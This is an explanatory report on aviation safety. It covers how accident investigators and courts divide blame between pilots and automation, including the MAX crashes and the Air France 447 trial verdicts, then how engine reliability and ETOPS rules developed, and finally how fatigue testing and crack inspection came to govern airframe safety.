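Schutte and colleagues describe how people argue from this figure for more automation: humans cause most accidents and investigators hardly ever find automation at fault, so more automation and fewer humans must be safer. They ask why, in that case, accidents from human error haven't fallen as much as the pilot's role has. Part of their answer is that designers often automate whatever they can and give pilots the "leftovers", which tend to be difficult and unconnected tasks. Baker and colleagues' data suggest that pilot-error mishaps did become rarer at US airlines, so Schutte and colleagues overstate the puzzle. But if pilots handle mainly the hard cases, their error rate is a poor guide to how well a machine would handle the same cases.

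### How investigators word causes

US law requires the NTSB to determine the "probable cause" of an accident. The board usually does this in a sentence or two and then lists contributing factors. ICAO's international standards allow investigators to give causes, contributing factors or both. They state that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Australian investigators have preferred the term "contributing safety factors". When a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up unexpectedly near Perth in 2005, one such factor was a software anomaly that let the flight computers use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty.

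When an accident report separates the probable cause from the contributing factors, a newspaper that prints only the probable cause can end up blaming the pilots alone. In the Asiana 214 report, the probable cause consists of the crew's mismanaged descent, unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of speed and late decision to abandon the landing. The report lists the complexity of the autothrottle, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanation of it, among the contributing factors, along with fatigue and training.

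Accident statistics lose even more detail. The international classification allows several categories per accident, but the published tables use only one, so the two MAX crashes ended up in different categories. Boeing's regional tables do not name the flights, but the death tolls identify them. The only fatal accident listed for Eastern and Southern Africa in 2016–2025, with 157 deaths under system failure, is Ethiopian 302. The Asia-Pacific table lists no system failures and two losses of control. In that region, 34% of the 550 deaths, or about 187, occurred during climb. That is close to the 189 deaths on Lion Air 610, and loss of control is the only category listed there that fits that crash.

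"Loss of control" describes how a flight ended and "system failure" describes how the trouble began, so neither category assigns blame. But a reader who takes the first to mean the pilots were at fault and the second to mean the machine was would draw opposite conclusions from two crashes that involved the same software.

### The case for blaming the crew

If other crews cope with a failure, the failure alone can't explain a crash. Thirteen crews lost reliable speed readings in an A330 or A340 and kept control. The crew on the flight before Lion Air 610 stopped MCAS and completed the flight. Turkish Airlines pilots had experienced similar altimeter faults shortly before the Amsterdam crash and landed safely.

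Airbus pilots also had a memory drill for unreliable speeds, and Boeing pilots had a checklist for a stabilizer that moves by itself. Pilots need no special procedure to know that someone must watch the speed on an approach. PARC/CAST concluded that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots to deal with risks as they arise, so a crew that fails to do this has failed at part of its job, whatever the automation did.

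The argument that pilots should have followed procedures is weaker than the argument that other crews coped. None of the thirteen crews seems to have used the Airbus drill, so the drill can't explain their success. The Ethiopian crew did turn off the electric trim, as instructed, and then could not move the stabilizer by hand. PARC/CAST also found that pilots may depart from a procedure because it doesn't fit the situation, they don't have time to finish it, it is too detailed, or skipping it has never had bad consequences. Only the last reason looks like carelessness, and even then the airline has usually had the chance to notice the habit.

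### The case against

Anyone who reads an accident report already knows how the flight ended. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a little-known historical conflict and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who knew the real outcome rated it as more likely than others did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. Accident investigators face the same difficulty. On Air France 447, the stall warning stands out in the transcript because the reader knows the aircraft was stalling. The pilots heard it along with other alarms, while their speed readings were wrong and they didn't know why the autopilot had disconnected.

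Some designs also lead many crews to make the same error, as in the incidents before Nagoya and the repeated mix-ups between the A320's two descent settings. Dismissing or retraining one crew leaves the next crew just as likely to make that error.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, offers an explanation for why crews still get the blame. It argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failures, protecting the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Control over such a system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, but people still look for one person in charge and tend to settle on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. Elish's main examples include Air France 447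 and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

PARC/CAST found conditions that would encourage this pattern. Manufacturers told the group that fear of lawsuits discourages them from sharing data about design weaknesses. They sometimes hold back an improvement because it could look like an admission that the earlier product was defective. The group also had trouble finding investigations that examined in depth the errors of anyone but front-line workers. It concluded that labels such as "pilot error" and "controller error" dominate the analysis and make it harder to see what led to the errors.

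Elish's argument explains how blame could be misplaced, but whether it was misplaced in a particular accident depends on how much control the pilots really had. The argument fits the MAX crashes well, since MCAS moved the stabilizer repeatedly and the Lion Air pilots didn't know it existed. It fits Air France 447 less well, because the automation had handed over control and the aircraft responded to the pilot's inputs.

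### Would another crew have done the same?

One way to settle such disputes is to ask whether another crew with the same training, displays and time would probably have done the same. The British psychologist James Reason popularised a version of this in the 1990s as the substitution test. If another crew would have done the same, the explanation lies mainly in the equipment, the training or the situation; otherwise, investigators need to explain why this crew acted differently.

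The best evidence comes from other crews who faced the same problem, in flight or in a simulator, without knowing how it would end. Accident reports often lack this evidence. PARC/CAST noted that many investigations don't establish whether a crew's actions were typical of its airline or of pilots elsewhere.

| Accident | What is known about other crews | Would they probably have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
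| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 | Of three flights known to have had false MCAS activations, two crashed | Yes |
| Asiana 214 | Regulators had already warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour, but other crews landed by eye on the same runway | Misunderstand the autothrottle: quite possibly. Fail to watch the speed: probably not |
| Air France 447 | Thirteen crews kept control. On another flight, both pilots pulled up but pushed down when the stall warning sounded | Pull up at first: possibly. Keep pulling during the stall warning: probably not |

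The three MAX flights are a very small sample, but they cast doubt on the idea that an ordinary crew would nearly always have coped. If each crew had only a 10% chance of crashing, the probability of two or more crashes in three flights would be about 3% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The one crew that survived also had a third pilot in the cockpit.

The NTSB reached a similar conclusion in September 2019, when it made seven recommendations to the FAA about the assumptions behind the MAX's approval. The crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA expected, and the board saw the fault in those expectations rather than in the crews. It asked the FAA to make Boeing consider how all the alarms that a failure sets off would affect pilots' responses, and to work with human factors specialists on better methods for checking such assumptions. In effect, these checks would apply the substitution test before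 an accident instead of after it.

The board divided responsibility differently for Asiana 214. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said in 2014 that the crew had relied too heavily on automation without fully understanding how its parts interacted. He added that automation had made flying safer but that the human must be the boss. The test also supports a mixed verdict. Many 777 pilots might have expected the autothrottle to hold the speed, but far fewer would have let the aircraft slow to 27 knots below its target on a clear day.

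The test addresses responsibility but not prevention. Suppose one in every thousand crews that encounter a confusing mode makes an error. A comparable crew would almost certainly have avoided it, so the test attributes the error to the pilots. But if airline crews encounter the mode 10,000 times a year, about ten will make the error each year, and blaming each crew will not reduce that number. A rare mistake can therefore be both a crew's own error and a good reason to change the design.

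### Air France 447 in court

The French courts took 17 years to deal with the Air France 447 crash and reached opposite verdicts on much the same facts. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. According to The Connexion, Airbus and Air France both argued that pilot error caused the crash.

In April 2023 the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), though The Connexion counts two for the airline. But the court found "no certain causal link" between these acts and the accident (DW's *France*, 2023), and a probable link was not enough for a criminal conviction (The Week's *Air France and Airbus acquitted in plane crash that killed 228 people*).

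Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of manslaughter. It fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to its summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The table below lists the faults it found, from its *Les fautes retenues* (2026).

| Company | Fault | Why the court thought it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | No message in the first seconds to explain where the failure came from | The crew could have responded correctly |
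| Airbus | No stall-recovery procedure of the kind it introduced after the accident | Experts said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet |
| Airbus | Rated the probe failure "major" instead of "hazardous" | A higher rating would have led to changes in procedures and training, and allowed the aircraft's grounding |
| Airbus | Slow to inform airlines about the risk | Airlines put off decisions about training |
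| Air France | Missing or unsuitable training | The pilots were not prepared for the situation |
| Air France | Made too little use of its own crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009 | The pilots lacked information they needed |

The dispute over the rating resembles the one about MCAS, which Boeing also rated "major". In both cases, the manufacturer overestimated how well crews would cope.

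The appeal court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. It rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident. Both courts found the companies negligent, but they disagreed about whether better warnings and training would have changed the outcome.

That is a different question from the one in the substitution test. Another crew would probably have kept control, as thirteen crews did, but this crew might also have kept control with better preparation. Certainty is harder to justify, because the copilots' recent simulator practice with unreliable speed readings did not help them that night. The court's answer is that the training was the wrong kind, which is plausible, since it did not cover hand-flying at high altitude. The evidence seems to support the "probable" link of 2023 better than a certain one, though probability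 may not be the right standard for a criminal court.

The parties reacted to the ruling in line with their interests. The French pilots' union SNPL (2026), a party to the case, welcomed the finding that the crash was not an isolated human error. The president of the victims' association said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. A lawyer for the families said this could lead to another full trial, so the convictions may not be final.

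France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that a Paris criminal court made a similar ruling in September 2026, when it convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of manslaughter and fined it €225,000 over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people. On that flight, which Swiftair operated for Air Algérie, ice had probably blocked pressure sensors in the engines. The autothrottle then held the thrust too low, and the aircraft stalled. In both cases, contrary to the pattern Elish describes, responsibility extended beyond the pilots, but only after more than a decade.

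### The accidents that pilots prevent

Accident records show where pilots failed but leave out most of the times they succeeded. PARC/CAST found only one source that deliberately recorded good performance as well as bad: observers' notes on normal flights. Crews dealt with malfunctions on about 20% of those flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned it and entered it in the flight management system.

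Malfunctions played a part in more than half of the major incidents that the group studied, a much larger share than in the accidents it studied. The group regards those incidents as cases in which pilots kept a malfunction from becoming an accident. In 2008, for example, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power just before landing at Heathrow. Although no crew had faced this before, the pilots kept the aircraft level and under control until it hit the ground short of the runway, and everyone survived. Automation can also contribute to such rescues. When US Airways 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the A320's stall protection helped the captain.

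PARC/CAST found that investigators rarely describe in detail what the pilots did right, even when they study incidents like these. The group warned that changes to the aviation system could therefore remove something that safety depends on.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter to the argument for removing pilots. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in ten years, or 3.1 a year. If pilot error caused 70% of them, removing pilots would prevent at most about 2.2 a year. Airlines made 33.1 million flights in 2025 by Boeing's count. If 20% of those, or 6.6 million, had a malfunction, fatal accidents would increase if the automation failed to cope on more than one in three million of them (6.6 million ÷ 2.2).

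Most of these malfunctions are minor, and automation could deal with many of them without help. But the calculation leaves out bad weather, changed routes and mistakes by people on the ground, which pilots also handle. Judging whether automation could meet such a standard would require a good record of what pilots do when something goes wrong and nobody gets hurt, and airlines have hardly begun to collect one.

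## How did engines become reliable, and how much safety did that bring?

Airlines have counted engine shutdowns for decades, so the improvement in engines is much easier to measure than the effect of automation. In the 1960s a jet engine stopped in flight about once every 2,500 hours, while a modern one averages more than 100,000 hours between shutdowns. This improvement let airlines cross oceans with two engines instead of three or four. Better engines probably explain only a tenth to a quarter of the fall in fatal accidents since the 1960s, because even early jets could usually fly safely with one engine stopped.

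### How often engines stop

The in-flight shutdown rate is the number of times engines stop, or crews shut them down, per 1,000 engine hours. A two-engine aircraft that flies for five hours adds ten engine hours. *Engine Failure During Takeoff*, from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, gives a rate of about 0.4 for the jets of the 1960s and less than 0.01 for current engines. The airline-rating website AirlineRatings puts early jets at 0.9 and the GE90, which powers many Boeing 777s, at 0.001.

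The figures for early jets may differ because they cover different engines or years. The GE90 is unusually reliable, so the fall from 0.9 to 0.001 exaggerates the typical improvement. A fall from 0.4 to 0.01, a factor of 40, better represents the whole fleet.

Figures for the last big piston engines are less complete. Crews jokingly called the four-engine Lockheed Constellation the world's best three-engine airliner because its engines often failed.

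Over a 20,000-hour career on four-engine jets of the 1960s, a pilot would accumulate 80,000 engine hours and could expect about 32 shutdowns. The same career on a 777 with GE90s would bring 40,000 engine hours and an average of 0.04 shutdowns, so about 24 in 25 such pilots would never have one. Pilots now practise engine failures almost entirely in simulators. Like reliable automation, reliable engines leave crews with little real experience of the failures they must be ready for.

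Most engine trouble is harmless. The ATSB counted 280 engine-related occurrences on Australian turbofan aircraft from 2008 to 2012, about one every 20,000 flight hours, many of them less serious than a shutdown. It rated 98% of the occurrences as having little or no risk of leading to an accident, and none injured anyone.

### What made engines more reliable

The largest piston engines had 18 or more cylinders, each with its own valves and spark plugs. Each piston stopped and reversed direction twice per turn of the crankshaft, which shook the engine. The main moving parts of a jet engine only spin. A compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor.

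The main difficulty in a jet engine is heat, because the gas entering a modern turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. Manufacturers developed nickel alloys that stay strong when hot, and later cast each blade as a single crystal, which stretches and cracks less. Cooler air from the compressor flows through channels inside the blades, and a ceramic coating protects the outside.

Airlines also learned to find worn engines before they failed. Sensors record temperatures, vibration and oil pressure, and analysts look for gradual changes. If an engine burns more fuel and its exhaust runs hotter at the same thrust, it is wearing out. Metal particles in the oil can reveal a damaged bearing. The airline can then remove the engine at a convenient time.

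The newest of these improvements is full-authority digital engine control (FADEC), which reached airliners in the 1980s. When a pilot moves the thrust lever, a computer on the engine measures temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds, then sets the fuel flow to produce the requested thrust. The computer also prevents the engine from spinning too fast or receiving fuel so quickly that the airflow through the compressor breaks down. Pilots using older mechanical controls had to watch many of these limits themselves. Each engine has its own FADEC with two channels, either of which can run the engine.

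### Certification tests

Before an engine enters service, its manufacturer has to show regulators that the engine can survive extreme conditions. According to AirlineRatings, the tests take up to two years.

| Test | What the engine must do |
|---|---|
| Endurance | Run for 150 hours, much of it at high power |
| Blade loss | Hold the debris inside its casing when a fan blade breaks off at full speed, without a dangerous fire |
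| Flock of medium-sized birds | Keep producing most of its thrust |
| One large bird | Fail safely, if it fails |
| Water and hail | Keep running in 4.5 tons of water a minute, and withstand three-quarters of a ton of hail in 30 seconds |

In the tests for blade loss and large birds, an engine may stop for good and still pass. The aim is to keep the failure from damaging the rest of the aircraft, which can fly on with the other engine. This doesn't always work. In 2018 a fan blade broke on Southwest 1380, a Boeing 737, pieces of the engine's outer cover smashed a cabin window, and one passenger died.

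### Crossing oceans on two engines

In 1953 US regulators barred two-engine airliners from routes more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport. Over the North Atlantic, this forced them to detour to stay near airports in Iceland or Greenland, according to Smithsonian Magazine. An exception known as ETOPS (Extended-range Twin-engine Operational Performance Standards) lets an aircraft fly further from an airport if its engines have a low enough shutdown rate. MiGFlug's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* gives the following limits.

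| Permitted diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Engine hours per shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 |

The rate for the jets of the 1960s, 0.4, was eight times even the first limit. The rate covers the world fleet of each combination of aircraft and engine, and it includes shutdowns for any reason. Other equipment, such as the cargo hold's fire suppression system, must also last through the diversion. Each airline also needs its own approval, based on its maintenance and training.

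A TWA Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris under the new rules on 1 February 1985, according to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*. It burned about 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than the three-engine aircraft it replaced. The FAA extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. Regulators at first wanted one or two years of proof in airline service, but the 777 entered service in 1995 with 180-minute approval because Boeing had done extra testing. The travel writer Michael Gebicki reports that a 777 flew for more than five hours on one engine during a test flight from Seattle to Taipei in October 2003. The 777 received approval for 330 minutes in 2011.

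### The chance of losing both engines

If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is easy to estimate. Let *r* be the shutdown rate per hour, *T* the length of the flight and *D* the length of the diversion. Either engine may fail first, with a probability of about 2*Tr*. The other then has to fail during the diversion, with a probability of about *Dr*. The chance of both is

2*Tr* × *Dr* = 2*TDr*²

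At the 180-minute limit, *r* is 0.02 per 1,000 hours, or 0.00002 per hour. On a seven-hour flight with a three-hour diversion:

1. The chance of a first shutdown is 2 × 7 × 0.00002, or 2.8 in 10,000.
2. The chance that the second engine stops during the diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000.
3. The chance of both is about 1.7 in 100 million.

This is slightly pessimistic, because most of the route is less than three hours from an airport. For comparison, Airbus's fatal accident rate for 2025 was 9 in 100 million flights.

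Because the formula squares the shutdown rate, halving the rate cuts the risk to a quarter. With engines as unreliable as those of the 1960s, the same flight would lose both engines about once in 150,000 trips, 400 times as often. At a shutdown rate of 0.01, it would lose both about once in 240 million trips.

AOPA's *Turbine Pilot* reported in 1999 that supporters of ETOPS considered twin-engine ETOPS flights safer than flights on aircraft with three or four engines. They pointed to the lower accident rates of newer twins, which is weak evidence because newer aircraft differ in many other ways. They had a better argument in the additional backup systems and stricter maintenance of ETOPS aircraft. Aircraft with more engines also have more engine failures, and an engine that breaks apart can damage the aircraft even if the others keep running.

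### Causes that reach both engines

The calculation fails when one cause stops both engines. In the example above, the chance of a first shutdown was 2.8 in 10,000. If one in 10,000 of those shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, this would add 2.8 in 100 million to the risk, which is more than the risk from independent double failures.

Maintenance can be such a cause. In 1983 mechanics left the seals off plugs in the oil systems of all three engines on an Eastern Air Lines L-1011, and all three lost oil after the plane left Miami. The crew shut one engine down, and after the other two stopped, they restarted the first and landed on it. MiGFlug notes that airlines now typically avoid having the same technician do the same job on both engines before an ETOPS flight. This reduces the chance that one person will repeat a mistake on both.

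An aircraft's engines also share a fuel supply. In 2001, an Air Transat A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. The crew fed the leaking side from the other tanks, both engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft glided to the Azores. Everyone survived. ETOPS rules had kept the aircraft within reach of an airport, but its engines' low shutdown rate did not protect it from losing its fuel.

British Airways Flight 38, a Boeing 777, lost power just before landing at Heathrow on 17 January 2008, after a long, cold flight from Beijing. British investigators concluded that traces of water in the fuel had probably frozen and built up inside the fuel pipes during the cruise. The ice came loose when the engines needed more fuel on the approach, and it blocked the devices that use hot engine oil to warm the fuel. Thrust fell on the right engine at about 720 feet and on the left engine seven seconds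 later. The engine computers opened the fuel valves fully, but too little fuel could get past the ice. The aircraft landed about 330 metres short of the runway. Rolls-Royce redesigned the fuel-warming devices so that ice could no longer block them.

A year later, on 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York. Each engine of the A320 took in at least two birds of about 8 pounds, and both lost nearly all their thrust. Engines of this type had passed a test with a single 4-pound bird, which required only that the engine shut down safely. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

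Independent failures can't plausibly explain two such events in a year. At a rate of 0.01, the chance that one engine stops on a two-hour flight and the other stops within the next minute is about 7 in a trillion. Even with 35 million flights a year, that would happen about once in 4,000 years.

### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, Air India 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed into a medical college hostel less than a minute after leaving Ahmedabad. One of the 242 people on board survived. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later. DW reported that both fuel control switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, just after the aircraft reached 180 knots.

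StratPost's *Timeline* places the fuel cutoff three seconds after liftoff. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not. Both fuel switches were back at "run" within about 14 seconds, and the engines began to restart, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

A pilot has to lift each switch over a small locking stop to move it, so investigators checked whether the lock had failed. In July 2026, the Indian government told parliament that tests had found no defect in the switch or its lock, according to Mishra, in *Ahmedabad Plane Crash*. The manufacturer was still examining the complete thrust control module in Seattle. The test results make it less likely that the switches slipped, but they do not show who or what moved them.

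In June 2026, the AAIB said it had meant the preliminary report only to present facts, not to assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). In July, it expected to have a draft of the final report by October. Roy's *Air India crash probe nearing completion* reports that in November the government told India's Supreme Court the investigation was almost finished and asked for two to three more weeks. The final report was still not public. The captain's father and a pilots' federation want an independent inquiry because they believe the preliminary report focused on the pilots without conclusive evidence.

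Whatever moved the switches, the engines stopped because they had no fuel. More reliable engines would have stopped too.

### How much of the safety gain came from engines?

Fatal accidents of all kinds have become so rare since the 1960s that the share of the improvement that came from preventing engine-failure accidents is roughly the share of fatal accidents that engine failures started back then. For example, if engine failures started 15 of every 100 fatal accidents in the 1960s, preventing those accidents accounts for about 15% of the improvement.

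That share depends on how one assigns causes. To measure the benefit of reliable engines, it makes sense to classify each accident by the event that started it, as Oster and his co-authors did in Issues in Science and Technology, because preventing an engine failure also prevents the events it would have caused.

Shutdown rates allow a rough estimate of the number of such accidents:

1. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, two-hour flights on two engines have about 40 shutdowns per million flights.
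2. Airlines made roughly 270 million flights from 2016 to 2025, which implies about 11,000 shutdowns. Boeing counts two fatal accidents from engine failure in that time, or about one for every 5,400 shutdowns.
3. At the 1960s rate of 0.4, two-hour flights on four engines had about 3,200 shutdowns per million flights. If one in 5,400 was fatal, engine failures caused about 0.6 fatal accidents per million flights. At AirlineRatings' figure of 0.9, they caused about 1.3.
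4. If jets then had around five fatal accidents per million flights in total, engines account for 12% to 27% of them.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because it relies on only two recent accidents and assumes that a shutdown is as dangerous now as it was then. A shutdown was less dangerous on a four-engine jet, which lost only a quarter of its thrust, but early engines may have been more likely to break apart violently. The estimate also leaves out any safety gained by replacing piston engines with jets.

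The rate of controlled flight into terrain fell by about 1.35 accidents per million departures between the 1960s and 2015, slightly more than even the higher estimate of the reduction from better engines. Cockpit warnings, better navigation and better training together have therefore probably prevented more fatal accidents than reliable engines have.

### Engine control is also automation

The gains from engines and from automation overlap, because FADEC is itself automation. It runs the same kind of feedback loop as an autopilot, and it can change the aircraft's energy state by controlling thrust.

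Much of the improvement came before FADEC was common. When regulators set the 120-minute limit of 0.05 in the mid-1980s, most airliners still had mechanical engine controls, perhaps with some electronic help. Engines that met that limit had already improved eightfold on the 1960s rate. FADEC, better materials and better monitoring all contributed to the further fivefold fall to 0.01.

FADEC seems to have confused pilots much less than autopilots have, probably because pilots don't share its task. They don't set the fuel flow by hand, so they don't suddenly have to take over when a channel fails. But digital control also created a new way for several engines to fail at once. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M, a four-engine military transport, crashed near Seville on a test flight, killing four people. Someone had accidentally erased data that the engine computers needed to interpret their sensors,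 and three engines stopped responding properly to the pilots' commands.

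## How did testing of materials and structures make aircraft safer?

Engineers learned from tests how fast cracks grow in metal, and regulators used the results to require airlines to look for cracks before they become dangerous. The main improvements came after crashes showed that the existing method relied on a wrong assumption. Structural failures now cause very few fatal accidents. But the MD-11 that lost an engine at Louisville in 2025 had a kind of damage that mechanics had been finding on other MD-11s for 23 years.

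### Metal fatigue

A metal part that easily carries a load once can break after carrying it thousands of times, which is called metal fatigue. On every flight, air pressure in the cabin stretches the fuselage, and the metal relaxes as the aircraft descends. The stress is highest at sharp corners and the edges of holes. At the edge of a small round hole in a wide sheet, it is about three times the average. A tiny crack can start there and lengthen slightly on each flight. As the crack grows, the remaining metal carries more of the load, until it breaks under the load of an ordinary flight.

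### The Comet and the water tank

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up while climbing out of Rome in 1954, one near Elba in January and one near Naples in April, killing all 56 people on board. After the first crash, according to the FAA case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, de Havilland modified everything it suspected of causing the crash. It did not suspect fatigue in the fuselage, and the second Comet crashed 16 days after flights resumed.

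Investigators then put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin to simulate the pressure of a flight. Water hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the cabin apart as it would if the cabin were pressurized with air. The fuselage failed at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window. Searchers later recovered part of the Elba aircraft's roof, which had fatigue damage at a similar opening for a radio antenna.

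De Havilland had tested a fuselage too, and it had lasted far longer.

| Fuselage | Pressure cycles before it failed |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test fuselage | 16,000 |
| Water-tank fuselage | 3,060 (1,230 in flight, 1,830 in the tank) |
| Elba aircraft | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft | 900 |

De Havilland had earlier used the same fuselage for a strength test at up to twice the normal pressure. This overload made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than in the Comets that airlines flew. From 1956, British rules required fatigue tests to use a cabin that had not been through a strength test.

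The Comet's designers had followed the safe-life approach, in which airlines retire or overhaul a structure before its fatigue life runs out, and had planned on 10,000 flights. Safe-life depends heavily on accurate testing and has to allow for variation between aircraft. Even excluding de Havilland's misleading result, the longest life in the table is more than three times the shortest.

### Fail-safe design and the Lusaka crash

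Boeing and other manufacturers preferred fail-safe design. A fail-safe structure has several load paths, so if one part breaks, the others carry its load until someone notices the damage.

On 14 May 1977, a Dan-Air Boeing 707 cargo plane was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, when the right side of its horizontal stabilizer broke off. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all six people on board. FAA's *Boeing 707-300* traces the failure to changes Boeing had made to the tail. On earlier 707s, Boeing had broken the top of the stabilizer's rear spar (its main beam) in tests and shown that the rest would hold. For the 707-300, which had a larger stabilizer with an extra strip of metal in the spar, Boeing relied on those tests and new calculations. When the stabilizer proved too flexible in flight tests, Boeing also replaced part of its aluminium skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin put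 more load on the fasteners, and a crack started at one of their holes, in an area Boeing had not analysed.

The crack grew for about 7,200 flights before the top strip of the spar broke. The rest of the spar then failed before any inspection could find the break. After the crash, engineers cut the same strip on another 707-300 stabilizer, and the spar broke under about the same load as on the final approach. In Wilkinson's *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (1979), Britain's Accidents Investigation Branch concluded that the structure could not be called fail-safe. Neither US nor British rules had required fatigue tests for a structure that its manufacturer declared fail-safe. When airlines checked the other 707-300s, they found cracks in the same strip on 38 of 521 aircraft.

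In December 1978 the FAA introduced a rule based on damage tolerance. Manufacturers had to work out how cracks would grow in their structures and schedule inspections to find them in time. A second load path still helps, but it doesn't remove the need for these inspections.

### How often to inspect

To set the inspection interval, engineers need to know how long a crack takes to grow from a length that inspectors can detect to a length at which the part may break. The usual starting point is a law that the American engineer Paul Paris and colleagues developed in the early 1960s:

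da/dN = *C*(Δ*K*)^*m*

Here *a* is the size of the crack and *N* the number of flights, so da/dN is the growth per flight. *C* and *m* come from laboratory tests on the metal, and cracks grow by much the same law in an aircraft, whereas pilots' mistakes with automation follow no such law. Δ*K* measures how severely each flight loads the tip of the crack. For a crack through a wide sheet,

Δ*K* = Δσ√(π*a*)

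where Δσ is the change in stress during a flight and *a* is half the crack's length.

Suppose an aluminium sheet undergoes a stress change of 100 megapascals per flight, with *m* = 3 and *C* = 10^−10 for lengths in metres. These values are made up but realistic. Suppose also that inspectors can reliably find a crack 10 millimetres long, and that the sheet may break when the crack reaches 100 millimetres.

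1. At 10 millimetres, *a* is 0.005 metres and Δ*K* is 100 × √(π × 0.005), or 12.5. The crack grows by 12.5³ × 10^−10 metres per flight at each end, which is 0.0002 millimetres.
2. At 100 millimetres, Δ*K* is 39.6 and each end grows by 0.006 millimetres per flight, about 30 times as fast.
3. Adding up the growth between those lengths gives *N* = 2/(*C*Δσ³π^1.5) × (1/√0.005 − 1/√0.05), or about 35,000 flights.
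4. The longest acceptable interval is half of that, about 17,000 flights.

If inspections were 35,000 flights apart, a crack that became detectable just after one inspection would be close to breaking the sheet by the next, and inspectors would have only one chance to find it. Halving the interval would give them two chances. Most of the growth also comes late, with the crack growing only from 10 to 23 millimetres in the first half of the 35,000 flights.

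Finding smaller cracks helps more than making the sheet tolerate longer ones. Inspectors would have about 64,000 flights to catch a crack if they could find it at 4 millimetres, but only about 39,000 if the sheet could instead survive a 200-millimetre crack.

Underestimating the stress is dangerous because a crack's growth rate is proportional to the cube of the stress. If the true stress were twice the assumed value, the crack would grow eight times as fast and become critical in only about 4,300 flights. With inspections every 17,000 flights, about three-quarters of such cracks would break the sheet before an inspection could find them. The Comet's window corners and the 707's steel skin both created higher stresses than the designers expected.

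On the Lusaka aircraft, the crack took about 3,500 flights to cross the exposed surface of the metal, so inspectors would have had to check at least every 1,750 flights to have two chances to find it. The FAA later ordered inspections every 375 flights, which would give at least nine chances.

### Finding the cracks

Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws without damaging the part. The common methods suit different flaws.

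| Method | How it works | What it finds best |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | A mechanic looks for cracks, bulges, corrosion or loose rivets | Larger damage on visible surfaces |
| Dye penetrant | Dye soaks into a crack and seeps back out after the mechanic wipes the surface | Fine cracks that reach the surface |
| Eddy current | A coil creates electric currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs them | Small cracks at or near the surface |
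| Ultrasound | Sound pulses reflect off a flaw | Flaws deep inside the metal |

Four days after the Lusaka crash, the FAA ordered a visual inspection of the 707s. Nine days later it required eddy current or dye testing. In July it required low-frequency eddy current testing, which reaches deeper into the metal.

No method finds every crack. A probability-of-detection curve shows the chance of finding a crack of each length. It starts near zero for tiny cracks, rises steeply over some range of lengths, and then levels off below 100%. To draw one, researchers give inspectors many samples with known cracks, mixed with sound ones to reveal false alarms. They often look for the length at which they can be 95% confident that inspectors find at least 90% of cracks. Finding 29 cracks out of 29 is enough, because if the true detection rate were 90%, the chance of finding them all would be only 0.9^29,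 or about 5%. Safety depends on the length of the largest crack inspectors might miss, and the smallest crack they have ever found is a poor guide to that length.

If each inspection finds 90% of cracks and the misses are independent, two inspections together miss 1%. In a fleet with 38 cracked aircraft, one inspection would miss about four of them on average, and two would miss fewer than one. But a poorly trained mechanic may miss the same crack each time for the same reason.

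### Aloha 243 and ageing fleets

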